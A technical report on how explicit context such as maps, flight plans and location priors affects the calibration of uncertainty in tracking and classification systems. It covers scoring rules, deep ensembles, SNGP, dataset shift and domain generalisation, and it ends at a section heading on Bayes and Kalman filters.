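# Using maps, plans and other explicit context to calibrate AI uncertainty

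## What calibrated uncertainty means and what counts as context

Many AI systems attach a measure of confidence to their outputs. An image classifier gives a probability for each label, and a tracking system draws a region around an object's estimated position. Such a measure is calibrated when it matches how often events happen, so that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. Neural networks usually learn their confidence from the same data as their answers. Designers can also supply knowledge that the sensors do not provide, such as a road map, a flight plan or a traffic rule. Whether this knowledge makes the stated confidence more accurate has to be tested.

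Suppose a radar tracker reports a vehicle's position with an ellipse that should contain the vehicle 95% of the time but contains it only 70% of the time. A motion planner that steers clear of the ellipse is designed to accept a 5% chance that the vehicle is outside it, but the real chance is 30%, and nothing in the tracker's output reveals this.

Overconfidence causes a different problem in a fusion system, which combines several sensors into one estimate and weights each by the inverse of its stated variance. If a tracker's 95% ellipse contains only 70% of its errors, its true variance is about 2.5 times the stated one, assuming the errors are Gaussian in two dimensions and the ellipse has the right shape. When this tracker is paired with an equally accurate sensor whose stated variance is correct, the two should get equal weight, but the tracker gets 71%. This makes the fused position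 slightly worse, with a variance 18% above the best attainable. The fused uncertainty is much less accurate, because the stated variance is about half the true one, and this error carries into every later stage of the system.

*CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) studied this dependence in a system that tracks pedestrians with several cameras. The covariance (the matrix that holds the variances of the errors and their correlations) affects whether detections from two cameras count as the same person, how much weight each detection gets, and how far a new detection moves the track. One baseline multiplied hand-designed covariances by a single constant fitted to data. Its ellipses should have held 86% of the errors, but they held 80% on clean footage and an average of 66% under simulated bad weather, image noise and discoloration.

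Kalman filters, the standard recursive estimators for tracking, can go wrong in the same way. Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, simulated several systems and measured how often nominal 95% confidence regions contained the true state. With linear motion, Gaussian noise and a correct model, they did so about 95% of the time. Coverage was 86% for a pendulum and 58% for the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system, and both figures varied widely between runs. In a one-dimensional nonlinear test, coverage was 84% when the filter had the right equation of motion and 9% when it had a wrong one. Calibration can therefore depend heavily on whether explicit knowledge, such as an equation of motion, is correct.

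However, better calibration does not always improve tracking. Roberts and colleagues tested trackers on clean footage from WildTrack, a dataset from seven outdoor cameras. The best one used hand-tuned covariances that were too large, so its ellipses held 94% of errors instead of 86%. The team's learned covariances were better calibrated but produced worse tracking.

### Measures of calibration and sharpness

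Coverage is the share of cases in which a predicted region contains the true value. A 95% region is calibrated if its coverage is 95%. Sharpness is how concentrated a prediction is. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. They recommend making predictions as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and much of the forecasting literature has adopted this recommendation.

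For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ forecasts into $M$ bins by their stated probability. In each bin $B_m$, compare the average stated probability, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of forecasts that came true, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

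Suppose a classifier labels 200 objects, with these results:

| Average stated confidence | Objects | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 4 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.11, so confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the error, which here is always overconfidence. The result also depends on the bins, because overconfident and underconfident forecasts in the same bin cancel out.

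The negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It is the average penalty for giving low probability to what happened:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ the outcome and $p$ the predicted probability, or the predicted density if the outcome is a continuous quantity. An event that happens after a forecast of 90% costs 0.11. If the forecast was 10% it costs 2.3, and if it was 1% it costs 4.6, so the NLL is very hard on confident mistakes. For a Gaussian prediction with error $e$ and covariance $R$, the penalty is, up to a constant,

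$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} R^{-1} e + \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det R$$

The first term grows when the covariance is too small for the errors, and the second grows with the covariance itself, so a model cannot lower its penalty just by predicting a very large covariance. The quantity $e^{\top} R^{-1} e$ can also be used as a separate check, because in two dimensions it should average 2. *ModTrack* (2026), the tracker that CalibTrack builds on, includes a test of this kind. It labels a covariance overconfident when the average error is too large for it and conservative when the average error is too small.

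Two further scores appear often in experiments. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ of an event and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: $(p-y)^2$. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a quantity such as a position or a speed. With $F$ as the predicted cumulative distribution (the probability that the quantity is at most $x$),

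$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 when $y \le x$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same unit as the quantity, and for a forecast that is a single number it equals the absolute error.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that the Brier score, the NLL and the CRPS are all strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating the distribution it believes. ECE lacks this property. Average scores can still hide performance on rare extremes, which often matter most for safety. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), a study of electricity demand, a change to the model lowered the CRPS by just over 1%, from 285 to 281 megawatts, but improved the loss at the lowest percentile of the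 forecasts by 14%.

### Why a low calibration error is not enough

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 vehicles at a junction turn left. One forecaster ignores the individual vehicle and always gives a 30% chance of a left turn. All its forecasts fall into one bin, where the observed share of left turns is also 30%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

A second forecaster has a lane map. Of the 1,000 vehicles, 250 are in the left-turn lane, and 225 of those turn left. Of the 750 in other lanes, 75 turn left. This forecaster gives a 90% chance of a left turn to vehicles in the turning lane and 10% to the rest, which also produces an ECE of zero. A third forecaster uses the same map but states 99.9% and 0.1%.

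| Forecaster | Stated probability | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Lane map | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Lane map, overconfident | 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.692 |

The first two forecasters have the same ECE, although only the second helps a driver waiting to cross. Their Brier scores differ. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating cases whose frequencies differ (the resolution), plus the variance of the outcome. This gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for the base rate and 0 − 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.09 for the lane map. The map improves the forecast entirely through resolution, so an experiment that reported only ECE would have found no effect. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes that the CRPS splits in the same way.

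The overconfident forecaster in the last row does far better than the base rate on the Brier score but worse on the NLL. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A claim that context improved "the uncertainty" therefore means little unless we know which score improved.

Gneiting and colleagues ran a similar comparison for continuous quantities. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a state from a standard normal distribution, then drew an outcome around that state with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state, while a "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time, and the climatological forecaster's did so 90.7% of the time. But the climatological intervals were 41% wider, and that forecaster's continuous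 ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, was 0.78, compared with 0.56 for the ideal forecaster.

In the same simulation, one forecaster assigned each task at random to one of three assistants, of whom one always aimed too high, one always aimed too low, and one gave distributions that were too wide. Every forecast was wrong, yet the 90% intervals contained the outcome 89.5% of the time. Coverage can therefore be good on average even when calibration is poor in every identifiable group of cases. For a tracker, the groups might be motorways and junctions, or clear weather and rain. Roberts and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted detections by the detector's confidence. Under adverse conditions, covariances corrected by a single constant gave an average score of about 31 for the least confident fifth of detections, whereas a calibrated covariance gives 2.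 Fitting a separate constant for each condition reduced the problem, but the ellipses were still too small for the least confident detections and too large for the most confident.

A stronger requirement removes much of this difficulty. Whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes in those cases must follow that distribution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) reports that, among forecasts that meet this requirement, the sharpest also has the lowest loss. The first two rows of the junction table meet it, and the sharper of the two has the lower loss.

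### Kinds of uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome. If half the cars at a fork go each way, the forecast for the next car will still be 50% after another thousand hours of footage. A tracker that has seen only five cars there also has epistemic uncertainty, because five cars are too few to show whether the true share going one way is 50% or 80%.

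The boundary depends on what information the system has. The driver's choice is random given only radar data, but knowing the car's planned route removes most of that randomness. Context can therefore reduce uncertainty that more data of the same kind could not.

Epistemic uncertainty matters most for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on, such as street scenes from another city. Training shapes a network's confidence as well as its answers, and ordinary training does not penalize confidence on inputs that never occur in the training set. Even a straight line fitted to a few points has a similar problem, because its error band describes the scatter around the line and assumes that the line continues, which may be false far from the data.

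In some applications, the missing inputs are the important ones. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, observe that real datasets contain hardly any scenes in which the car is about to hit something, partly for ethical reasons. According to DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary of research for military coalitions, restrictions on data sharing lead to high epistemic uncertainty and, potentially, disastrous decisions.

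### What counts as context

Context, or side knowledge, is explicitly stated information about the situation that is not part of the sensor reading. For example, a camera image of a speed-limit sign is sensor data, while a map database entry giving the limit for that road is context. Having both is useful partly because they can disagree.

Context also differs from what a network has learned and stored in its weights. A model trained on American streets has, in some sense, learned that cars keep to the right, but nobody can look up that rule in the weights or switch it off when the model is used in Britain. The usual remedy is retraining. If the rule "traffic keeps right" is stated explicitly, an engineer can check whether it is true and quickly replace it. However, an explicit statement may be out of date or mistaken, and a system that relies on it will then be confidently wrong.

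Some cases are borderline. Detailed road maps begin as sensor data, because surveyors build them from earlier laser scans, but a car uses the finished map as a stated description of the road, so it counts as context. The label that identifies which camera took a picture also counts, though barely. Roberts and colleagues trained their network with this label, then retrained it without the label. Mean tracking scores over ten training runs hardly changed, which shows that correct context can add almost nothing.

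It can enter a system in six main ways:

- As an extra input, when a network receives a map alongside the camera image.
- Through the motion or sensor model, when an engineer writes the shape of the road into the equations that predict where a vehicle will go, or writes a known blind spot into those that predict what the sensor will register.
- As a prior, a probability distribution held before the data at hand are seen, which might favour routes that obey traffic rules.
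- As an output constraint, which penalises or removes predictions that break a rule, such as a path through a building.
- As a text prompt, when a user tells a language model in words what the situation is.
- As a correction after prediction, which rescales probabilities or widens regions, perhaps by different amounts in rain and in sunshine; conformal prediction, which sets the size of regions from past errors, can work this way.

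The most widely used classification of such methods is older and broader, and comes from the survey *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021). The survey defines informed machine learning as learning from data together with prior knowledge. That knowledge must exist beforehand and separately from the data, and developers must explicitly build it into the learning process. The survey sorts methods by where the knowledge comes from, what form it takes, and where it enters the learning process.

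The knowledge can come from the natural and social sciences, specialists' experience or everyday facts. It takes eight forms, including equations, logic rules, simulation results, knowledge graphs and probabilistic relations. It can enter the learning process at four points. Developers can add it to the training data, for example by using a simulator to generate extra examples. They can design the network so that knowledge shapes the hypothesis set, which is the set of functions the model could learn. They can use it to change the learning algorithm, usually through the loss function that training minimises. They can also check the final hypothesis, the trained model, against it and discard or flag predictions that contradict what is known.

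For the learning algorithm, von Rueden and colleagues give a general formula. Training looks for the function $f$ that minimises

$$\lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i)$$

The first term measures errors on labelled examples, the second discourages needless complexity (this $R$ is not the covariance above), and the third measures how far the predictions violate the stated knowledge. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance among the terms. The third term doesn't use the labels $y_i$, so developers can apply it to inputs whose right answers are unknown, including inputs from a new city.

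This taxonomy only partly fits this report's subject. It focuses on knowledge built into a model during training, whereas a flight plan is supplied for each flight. It also classifies methods by how they incorporate knowledge, not by how that knowledge affects the stated probabilities. Penalising a model for predicting that cars drive through walls may well make its predictions more accurate, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining probabilities match observed frequencies, so calibration has to be tested separately.

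### The Enabling Confidence programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sought calibrated outputs for practical use when it invited proposals in June 2022 for a programme called Enabling Confidence. The programme aimed to develop scalable methods for producing accurate statistical models of the outputs of machine learning systems, according to the call text in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts EC AIE opportunity*. Conventional estimators such as Kalman filters need a covariance for each input to combine sensors properly. The programme manager, Bryan Jacobs, told Nextgov's *Pentagon Calls for New Ideas in ‘Third Wave’ of AI Evolution* (2022) that machine learning components "do not currently fit well into the modern statistical processing paradigm".

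DARPA asked whether a learned system can carry the known noise of its sensors and surroundings through to its output with an acceptable amount of computation, and whether such components can work together, or with a Kalman filter, to reduce errors. *Military researchers interested in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes two obstacles the agency saw. A covariance may be too simple a summary of the uncertainty that emerges from a network, and the network's nonlinearities make exact calculation intractable. DARPA planned 18 months of work in two equal phases, with at most $1 million per proposal. The first phase was to show that accurate output covariances were feasible. The second was to generate them ten times faster and to demonstrate lower errors when a learned component fed a conventional estimator.

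DARPA also asserted in its call that even the most advanced existing techniques estimated only variances, not covariances. Errors in distance and speed, for example, often go together, and a filter that treats them as independent will misestimate both. The assertion is now out of date, because the CalibTrack network outputs a full covariance for each position in about two microseconds. But it does so only in two dimensions, and it learns the covariance from past errors. DARPA's first question was about carrying known sensor noise through a network, which CalibTrack does not do.

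There are few published results from the programme. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, announced an award to develop, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a system that detects objects in images and estimates the uncertainty of each detection, but the announcement describes only the aims. *Enabling Confidence in AI*, a 2023 slide deck by Jacobs, shows one example from the contractor STR. A network estimates the range and speed of targets from radar data, a second component estimates the uncertainty, and a statistical tracker uses both. A coloured plot indicates how closely the estimated uncertainty matches the truth, but the slides give no figures for coverage, tracking error or the tenfold speed-up. The slides show that a team built the kind of system DARPA had asked for, but not how well calibrated it was.

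## What context can add to a learned model

The main alternative to supplying context is letting a neural network learn its uncertainty from data alone. Two strong methods are deep ensembles, which compare several networks, and the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which ties a single network's confidence to an input's distance from the training data. A map or a plan improves the stated uncertainty only if it adds information these methods miss.

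### Deep ensembles and SNGP

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks and averaging their predictions. The recipe is short:

1. Give the network an output that describes a whole distribution. For a continuous quantity, this is a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$.
2. Train it with a proper score such as the NLL.
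3. Repeat this from several random starting points, typically five, each time using all the data in a different random order.
4. Average the predicted distributions.

For $M$ networks and a continuous quantity, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

where $\mu_*$ is the mean of the $\mu_m$. The first sum estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, which measures how much the networks disagree, estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks predict a vessel's speed as 10 and 14 knots, each with a variance of 4. The ensemble predicts 12 knots with a variance of 4 + 4 = 8. If the networks had agreed, the variance would have been 4.

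Networks in an ensemble, trained on the same data from different starting points, tend to agree on inputs similar to that data. They may disagree on other inputs, but this isn't guaranteed. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if every network is confident far from the training data, the ensemble will be too. This can easily happen, because an ordinary classifier's confidence grows with an input's distance from the boundary between classes, and an input can be far from both that boundary and the training data.

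Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, makes two changes to an ordinary network. One affects the hidden layers, which turn each input into a list of features. Training can give very different inputs almost identical features, so the network cannot distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input: $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha < 1$ times the distance between two inputs, the block scales that distance by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, so distinct inputs stay apart. To limit how much the correction changes, SNGP estimates at each training step how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector (its spectral norm), and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a limit. Developers tune the limit because a very low one makes the network less accurate.

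The other change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a probabilistic model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. SNGP passes the features through fixed random cosine functions to get a vector $\Phi(x)$, and learns weights $\beta$ on that vector. In the last pass through the training data it also computes a covariance $\Sigma$ for those weights. A new input then gets a score $m = \Phi^\top\beta$ with variance $v = \Phi^\top\Sigma\,\Phi$. With two classes, the stated probability is approximately

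$$p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where the sigmoid function converts a score into a probability. A score of 3 gives 95% if the variance is zero, but only 73% if the variance is 20. Very far from the training data the score itself goes to zero, and the probability to 50%.

Liu and colleagues prove that a forecaster with no information about an unfamiliar region gets the best worst-case result by assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes. Context such as a sea chart or a traffic rule can improve on this, since it may still hold where there are no training examples.

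The team tested both methods on standard image datasets, with and without artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. These were the ECEs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.047 |
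| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.050 |

Most of SNGP's gain on images came from the new output layer. A version without the limit on the weights had an ECE within 0.004 of the full method in every image test. The limit mattered more in a language task, identifying what a user was asking for, where the ECE was 0.075 without it and 0.014 with it.

### Calibration on unfamiliar data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift, meaning a change between the training data and the data in use. The researchers distorted images in 16 ways, at five strengths, and also shifted text and advertising data. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's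 scores by a constant fitted to held-out familiar data, worked only for familiar inputs and small shifts. On the advertising data it produced a worse Brier score than no correction. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

Some of these findings differ for newer networks. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new scanner or region. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles still helped, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models did best. However, improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data.

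*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image models were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas older networks were typically overconfident. When the images were corrupted, the recent models' ECE fell. This improvement was partly coincidental, because accuracy dropped faster than confidence and cancelled some of the original underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence on familiar images removed this benefit. For one model, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the strongest level of corruption. The results transferred poorly to medical images, where both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers.

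Large data shifts remain a problem for calibration. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, though their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are calibrated. But in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.206 at the strongest corruption, even though it was the best method tested. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that a less resource-intensive ensemble, built from variants of one pretrained network, was better calibrated than a deep ensemble under strong corruption.

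Ensembles also help less in some fields than in others. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that in computer vision, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more likelihood to test examples than a single network. For graph classifiers, the gain was below 1% and no larger under shift. For satellite images under heavy cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling left one model's ECE almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence, which supports the idea behind SNGP, but the remaining error was still large.

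### How much context is worth

Let $X$ be the sensor input, $Y$ the outcome and $C$ the context. Compare a forecaster that states the true distribution of $Y$ given $X$ with one that states the true distribution given both $X$ and $C$. The expected improvement in log score, which is the fall in expected NLL, is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(Y \mid X, C) - \log p(Y \mid X)\bigr] = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C) = I(Y; C \mid X) \ge 0$$

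Here $H$ is the conditional entropy, which is the lowest expected NLL any forecaster with that information can reach. The difference, $I(Y;C \mid X)$, is the conditional mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero if the context adds no information about the outcome beyond what the sensor input provides.

This holds only on average, so correct context can still make an individual forecast worse. It also assumes that both forecasters state true distributions. A model that cannot represent the true relationship may stay wrong even with unlimited data, and adding an input to a network trained on few examples can make its forecasts worse.

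Suppose a radar system has to state the probability that a vessel is a patrol boat. Patrol boats make up 90% of vessels in zone A and 10% in zone B, and the two zones have equal traffic. For simplicity, suppose the radar signal contains no information about the type of vessel. Without the zone as an input, the best forecast is 50% for every vessel. Like the base-rate forecast at the junction, this is perfectly calibrated, and its log loss (another name for the NLL) is 0.693. With the zone as an input, the best forecast is 90% in zone A and 10% in zone B, which is also calibrated and has a log loss of 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the mutual information between zone and vessel type.

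Suppose the operator sends the system only to zone A. The forecast without the zone is still 50%, but 90% of vessels are now patrol boats, so it is off by 40 percentage points. The forecast with the zone is still 90% and calibrated. An ensemble or SNGP would not detect the problem, because every radar signal looks like those in the training data and only the mix of vessels has changed. Context therefore protects calibration against a shift that can't be detected from the radar signals, as long as the link between zone and vessel type stays the same. If the patrols moved to zone B, the forecast with the zone would have a log loss of 2.08, three times that of the forecast without it.

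The zone label may also be wrong. If it is wrong for a share $q$ of vessels, only $0.9 - 0.8q$ of the vessels labelled A are patrol boats. A system that assumes the label is correct still assigns each of them a 90% probability of being a patrol boat. Accounting for label errors changes this probability to $0.9 - 0.8q$ for vessels labelled A and $0.1 + 0.8q$ for those labelled B.

| Share of wrong labels | Patrol boats among vessels labelled A | Log loss, label at face value | Log loss, label discounted |
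|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.501 | 0.471 |
| 20% | 74% | 0.677 | 0.573 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.852 | 0.641 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.204 | 0.693 |

Taking the label at face value does more harm than good once more than about 21% of labels are wrong. With the discount, the label helps until half are wrong, when it carries no information. Designers therefore need to know how often their context is wrong.

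Discounted forecasts can lose their calibration if the traffic changes, because they are calculated as if both zones were equally busy. With 20% of labels wrong and the system sent only to zone A, the forecasts give an average probability of 64% for patrol boats, but 90% of vessels are patrol boats. This 26-point error is smaller than an error of 40 points, but the forecasts are no longer calibrated. A designer can avoid this by updating the assumed share of traffic in each zone, if the new share is known.

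### Combining context with a classifier

In most systems the sensor input is informative too, so the system has to combine it with the context. One way is to train a network on both, which requires many examples that include both. Another is to keep the existing classifier and multiply its output by a separate prior. Bayes' theorem gives the rule

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(y \mid c)}{p(y)}$$

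provided that $x$ and $c$ are conditionally independent given $y$. This means that, among objects of the same class, the sensor input must carry no information about the context. The theorem then allows $p(x, c \mid y)$ to be split into $p(x \mid y)\,p(c \mid y)$, and rewriting each factor in terms of $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y \mid c)$ gives the rule. The division by $p(y)$ is necessary because both forecasts already include the base rate. Suppose a species makes up 10% of all sightings, a photograph gives it a 50% chance, and the location is uninformative, so that the location prior is also 10%. The correct answer is 50%, but without the division it would be 10%.

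With two classes, the calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose both classes are equally common overall, an image classifier gives one of them a probability of 80%, and a location prior gives it 10%. The odds for that class are 4 to 1 from the image and 1 to 9 from the location. Multiplying them gives 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

That answer is right only if the image and the location are separate pieces of evidence. If the classifier's 80% already reflects the location, perhaps because the background shows what kind of place it is, 31% is too low. Applying the location prior a second time gives odds of 4 to 81, or 5%. This mistake is called double counting. A test that measures only accuracy can miss it, because 31% and 5% both favour the other class. Double counting can happen with other kinds of context too. For example, a network that predicts vehicle paths may already have learned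 to keep its predicted paths on the road before anyone adds a prior that favours drivable areas.

One partial remedy is to raise the factor $p(y \mid c)/p(y)$ to a power between 0 and 1, chosen using held-out examples that include both images and locations. In the example above, a power of 0.5 would give 57%. But the right power depends on how much location information the images contain, which can differ in a new setting.

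Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, used the combination rule to identify species in photographs. Location can help distinguish species that look alike, such as two European toads that live in different places. They trained one network to recognise species in images and another to estimate which species are likely at a given place and time of year, then multiplied the outputs. They assumed all species were equally common, which let them leave out $p(y)$. They acknowledged that a photograph's background may reveal its location, but still assumed the rule was valid.

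The location prior raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7% on the 2018 edition of iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs from citizen scientists, and from 63.3% to 69.6% on the 2017 edition. It also helped a stronger classifier that used larger images, raising its accuracy on the 2018 data from 66.2% to 77.5%. The prior made almost no difference on a dataset of everyday categories such as "ipod", raising accuracy only from 50.2% to 50.7%. This fits the theory, since knowing where a photo was taken does little to help identify a music player.

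These results show that location was informative, but Mac Aodha and colleagues did not measure calibration, and there are reasons to doubt the combined probabilities. One is the risk of double counting. Another is that the prior was trained only on reported sightings, with no confirmed absences. The training treats a species as absent wherever nobody has reported it, which the team calls "a very strong assumption". It also gives each sighting a weight equal to the number of species, 8,142 in the 2018 data. The prior's outputs can therefore rank species well without matching how often each one occurs.

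The prior also reflects where people take photographs, especially North America, Europe and New Zealand. Mac Aodha and colleagues argue that this may not matter much if the test photographs have the same bias. But for a wildlife camera in a region with few photographers, the prior might give a common local species a very low probability. Some locations in the data are also inaccurate or deliberately obscured, which is the same problem as the wrong zone label.

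### New environments

The training data in the patrol-boat example included Zone A, but a system may also have to work in a zone, hospital or country that it has never encountered. Research on domain generalisation, which trains models on several environments so that they work in new ones, has studied when information about the environment helps. In this field, "context" often means a set of unlabelled inputs from the same environment, such as other scans from the same hospital. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) developed the idea that these inputs contain information about the task in that environment. A stated label, such as the model of the scanner, can provide the same information directly.

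Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, derived conditions for a set of inputs $S$ to improve predictions. With $E$ as the environment, two conditions are necessary:

- $I(E; S \mid X) > 0$: the set reveals something about the environment that the single input does not.
- $I(Y; E \mid X) > 0$: the environment reveals something about the outcome that the single input does not.

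Together the conditions are sufficient if the set identifies the environment exactly. A correct stated label does this by definition, so only the second condition matters for it. That condition concerns the mutual information from the patrol-boat example, with $E$ in place of $C$.

The conditions rule out a benefit from context in some cases. For example, naming the scanner that produced a medical scan adds nothing if the edge of the scan already identifies it. Context also adds nothing under pure covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same. It can help when the environment affects both the inputs and that relationship.

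However, these results concern ideal models that have learned the correct relationship for every input. A real network trained without examples of snow has not learned how cars behave in it, so an explicit rule about braking distances could help even under covariate shift. But Müller and colleagues also warn that a poorly fitted model can appear to benefit from context when a well-fitted one would not.

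Their experiments matched the theory. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one image was enough to identify the style, and context did not improve the predictions. On OfficeHome, which has images of household objects, a set of images helped identify the environment, but even the correct environment label did not improve the predictions.

In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to make predictions while it received unlabelled examples from the same environment one by one. They proved that in familiar environments, under certain assumptions, its expected log loss approaches $H(Y \mid X, E)$, the loss of a model given the correct environment label, as the number of examples grows. With no examples, the transformer performs like an ordinary model trained on all environments together.

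Their guarantee for new environments is narrower. It assumes two classes whose examples form Gaussian clusters, with positions, spreads and frequencies that differ between environments. Each training environment has a mirror image in which the two classes have swapped places. A suitable algorithm makes the best possible predictions in a new environment if that environment is closer to one of the training environments than to any mirror image. Otherwise, unlabelled examples may show that there are two clusters without showing which class each one represents. An explicit statement could identify the classes, if it is correct.

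Gupta and colleagues tested the transformer on handwriting from new writers. With no examples from the writer, its accuracy was 78.7%, about the same as an ordinary model's 79.3%. With 100 unlabelled examples, its accuracy rose to 87.8% overall, and from 59.8% to 70.6% for the worst-case writer. On tumour images from a new hospital, the transformer was 92.0% accurate with no examples from the hospital, compared with 68.6% for the ordinary model, and 100 examples lowered its accuracy to 90.8%. Its advantage there came from how it was trained, not from information about the new hospital. The team reported accuracy but not calibration, so the experiments do not show whether the stated probabilities also improved.

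Context can help detect unfamiliar conditions even when it cannot make the predictions accurate. Müller and colleagues trained models to predict bicycle rentals from weather data for every season except winter. On winter data, the mean squared error rose from 2.2 to 6.1 without context and from 2.1 to 5.7 with it. But sets of winter inputs differed so clearly from the training data that a detector based on such sets separated winter from the other seasons perfectly. A detector based on single inputs did little better than chance.

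In another experiment, the team used this kind of detection to choose between two models. The task was to classify handwritten digits whose background colour was a helpful clue in training but misleading in the new environment. A model that used the colour was 84.6% accurate in familiar environments and 10.2% accurate in the new one, while a model that used only the shape was about 73% accurate in both. Switching between them based on a set of inputs gave 84.1% accuracy in familiar environments and 73.1% in the new one. Switching based on single images gave only 14.0% in the new environment.

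## Maps and plans in classical target tracking and sensor fusion

Engineers who track aircraft and vehicles have used maps and plans for decades, mostly without neural networks. They write each assumption in a tracker as an equation, so a reader can see where a map is used and calculate its effect on the stated uncertainty, including when the map is wrong.

### The Bayes filter and the Kalman filter

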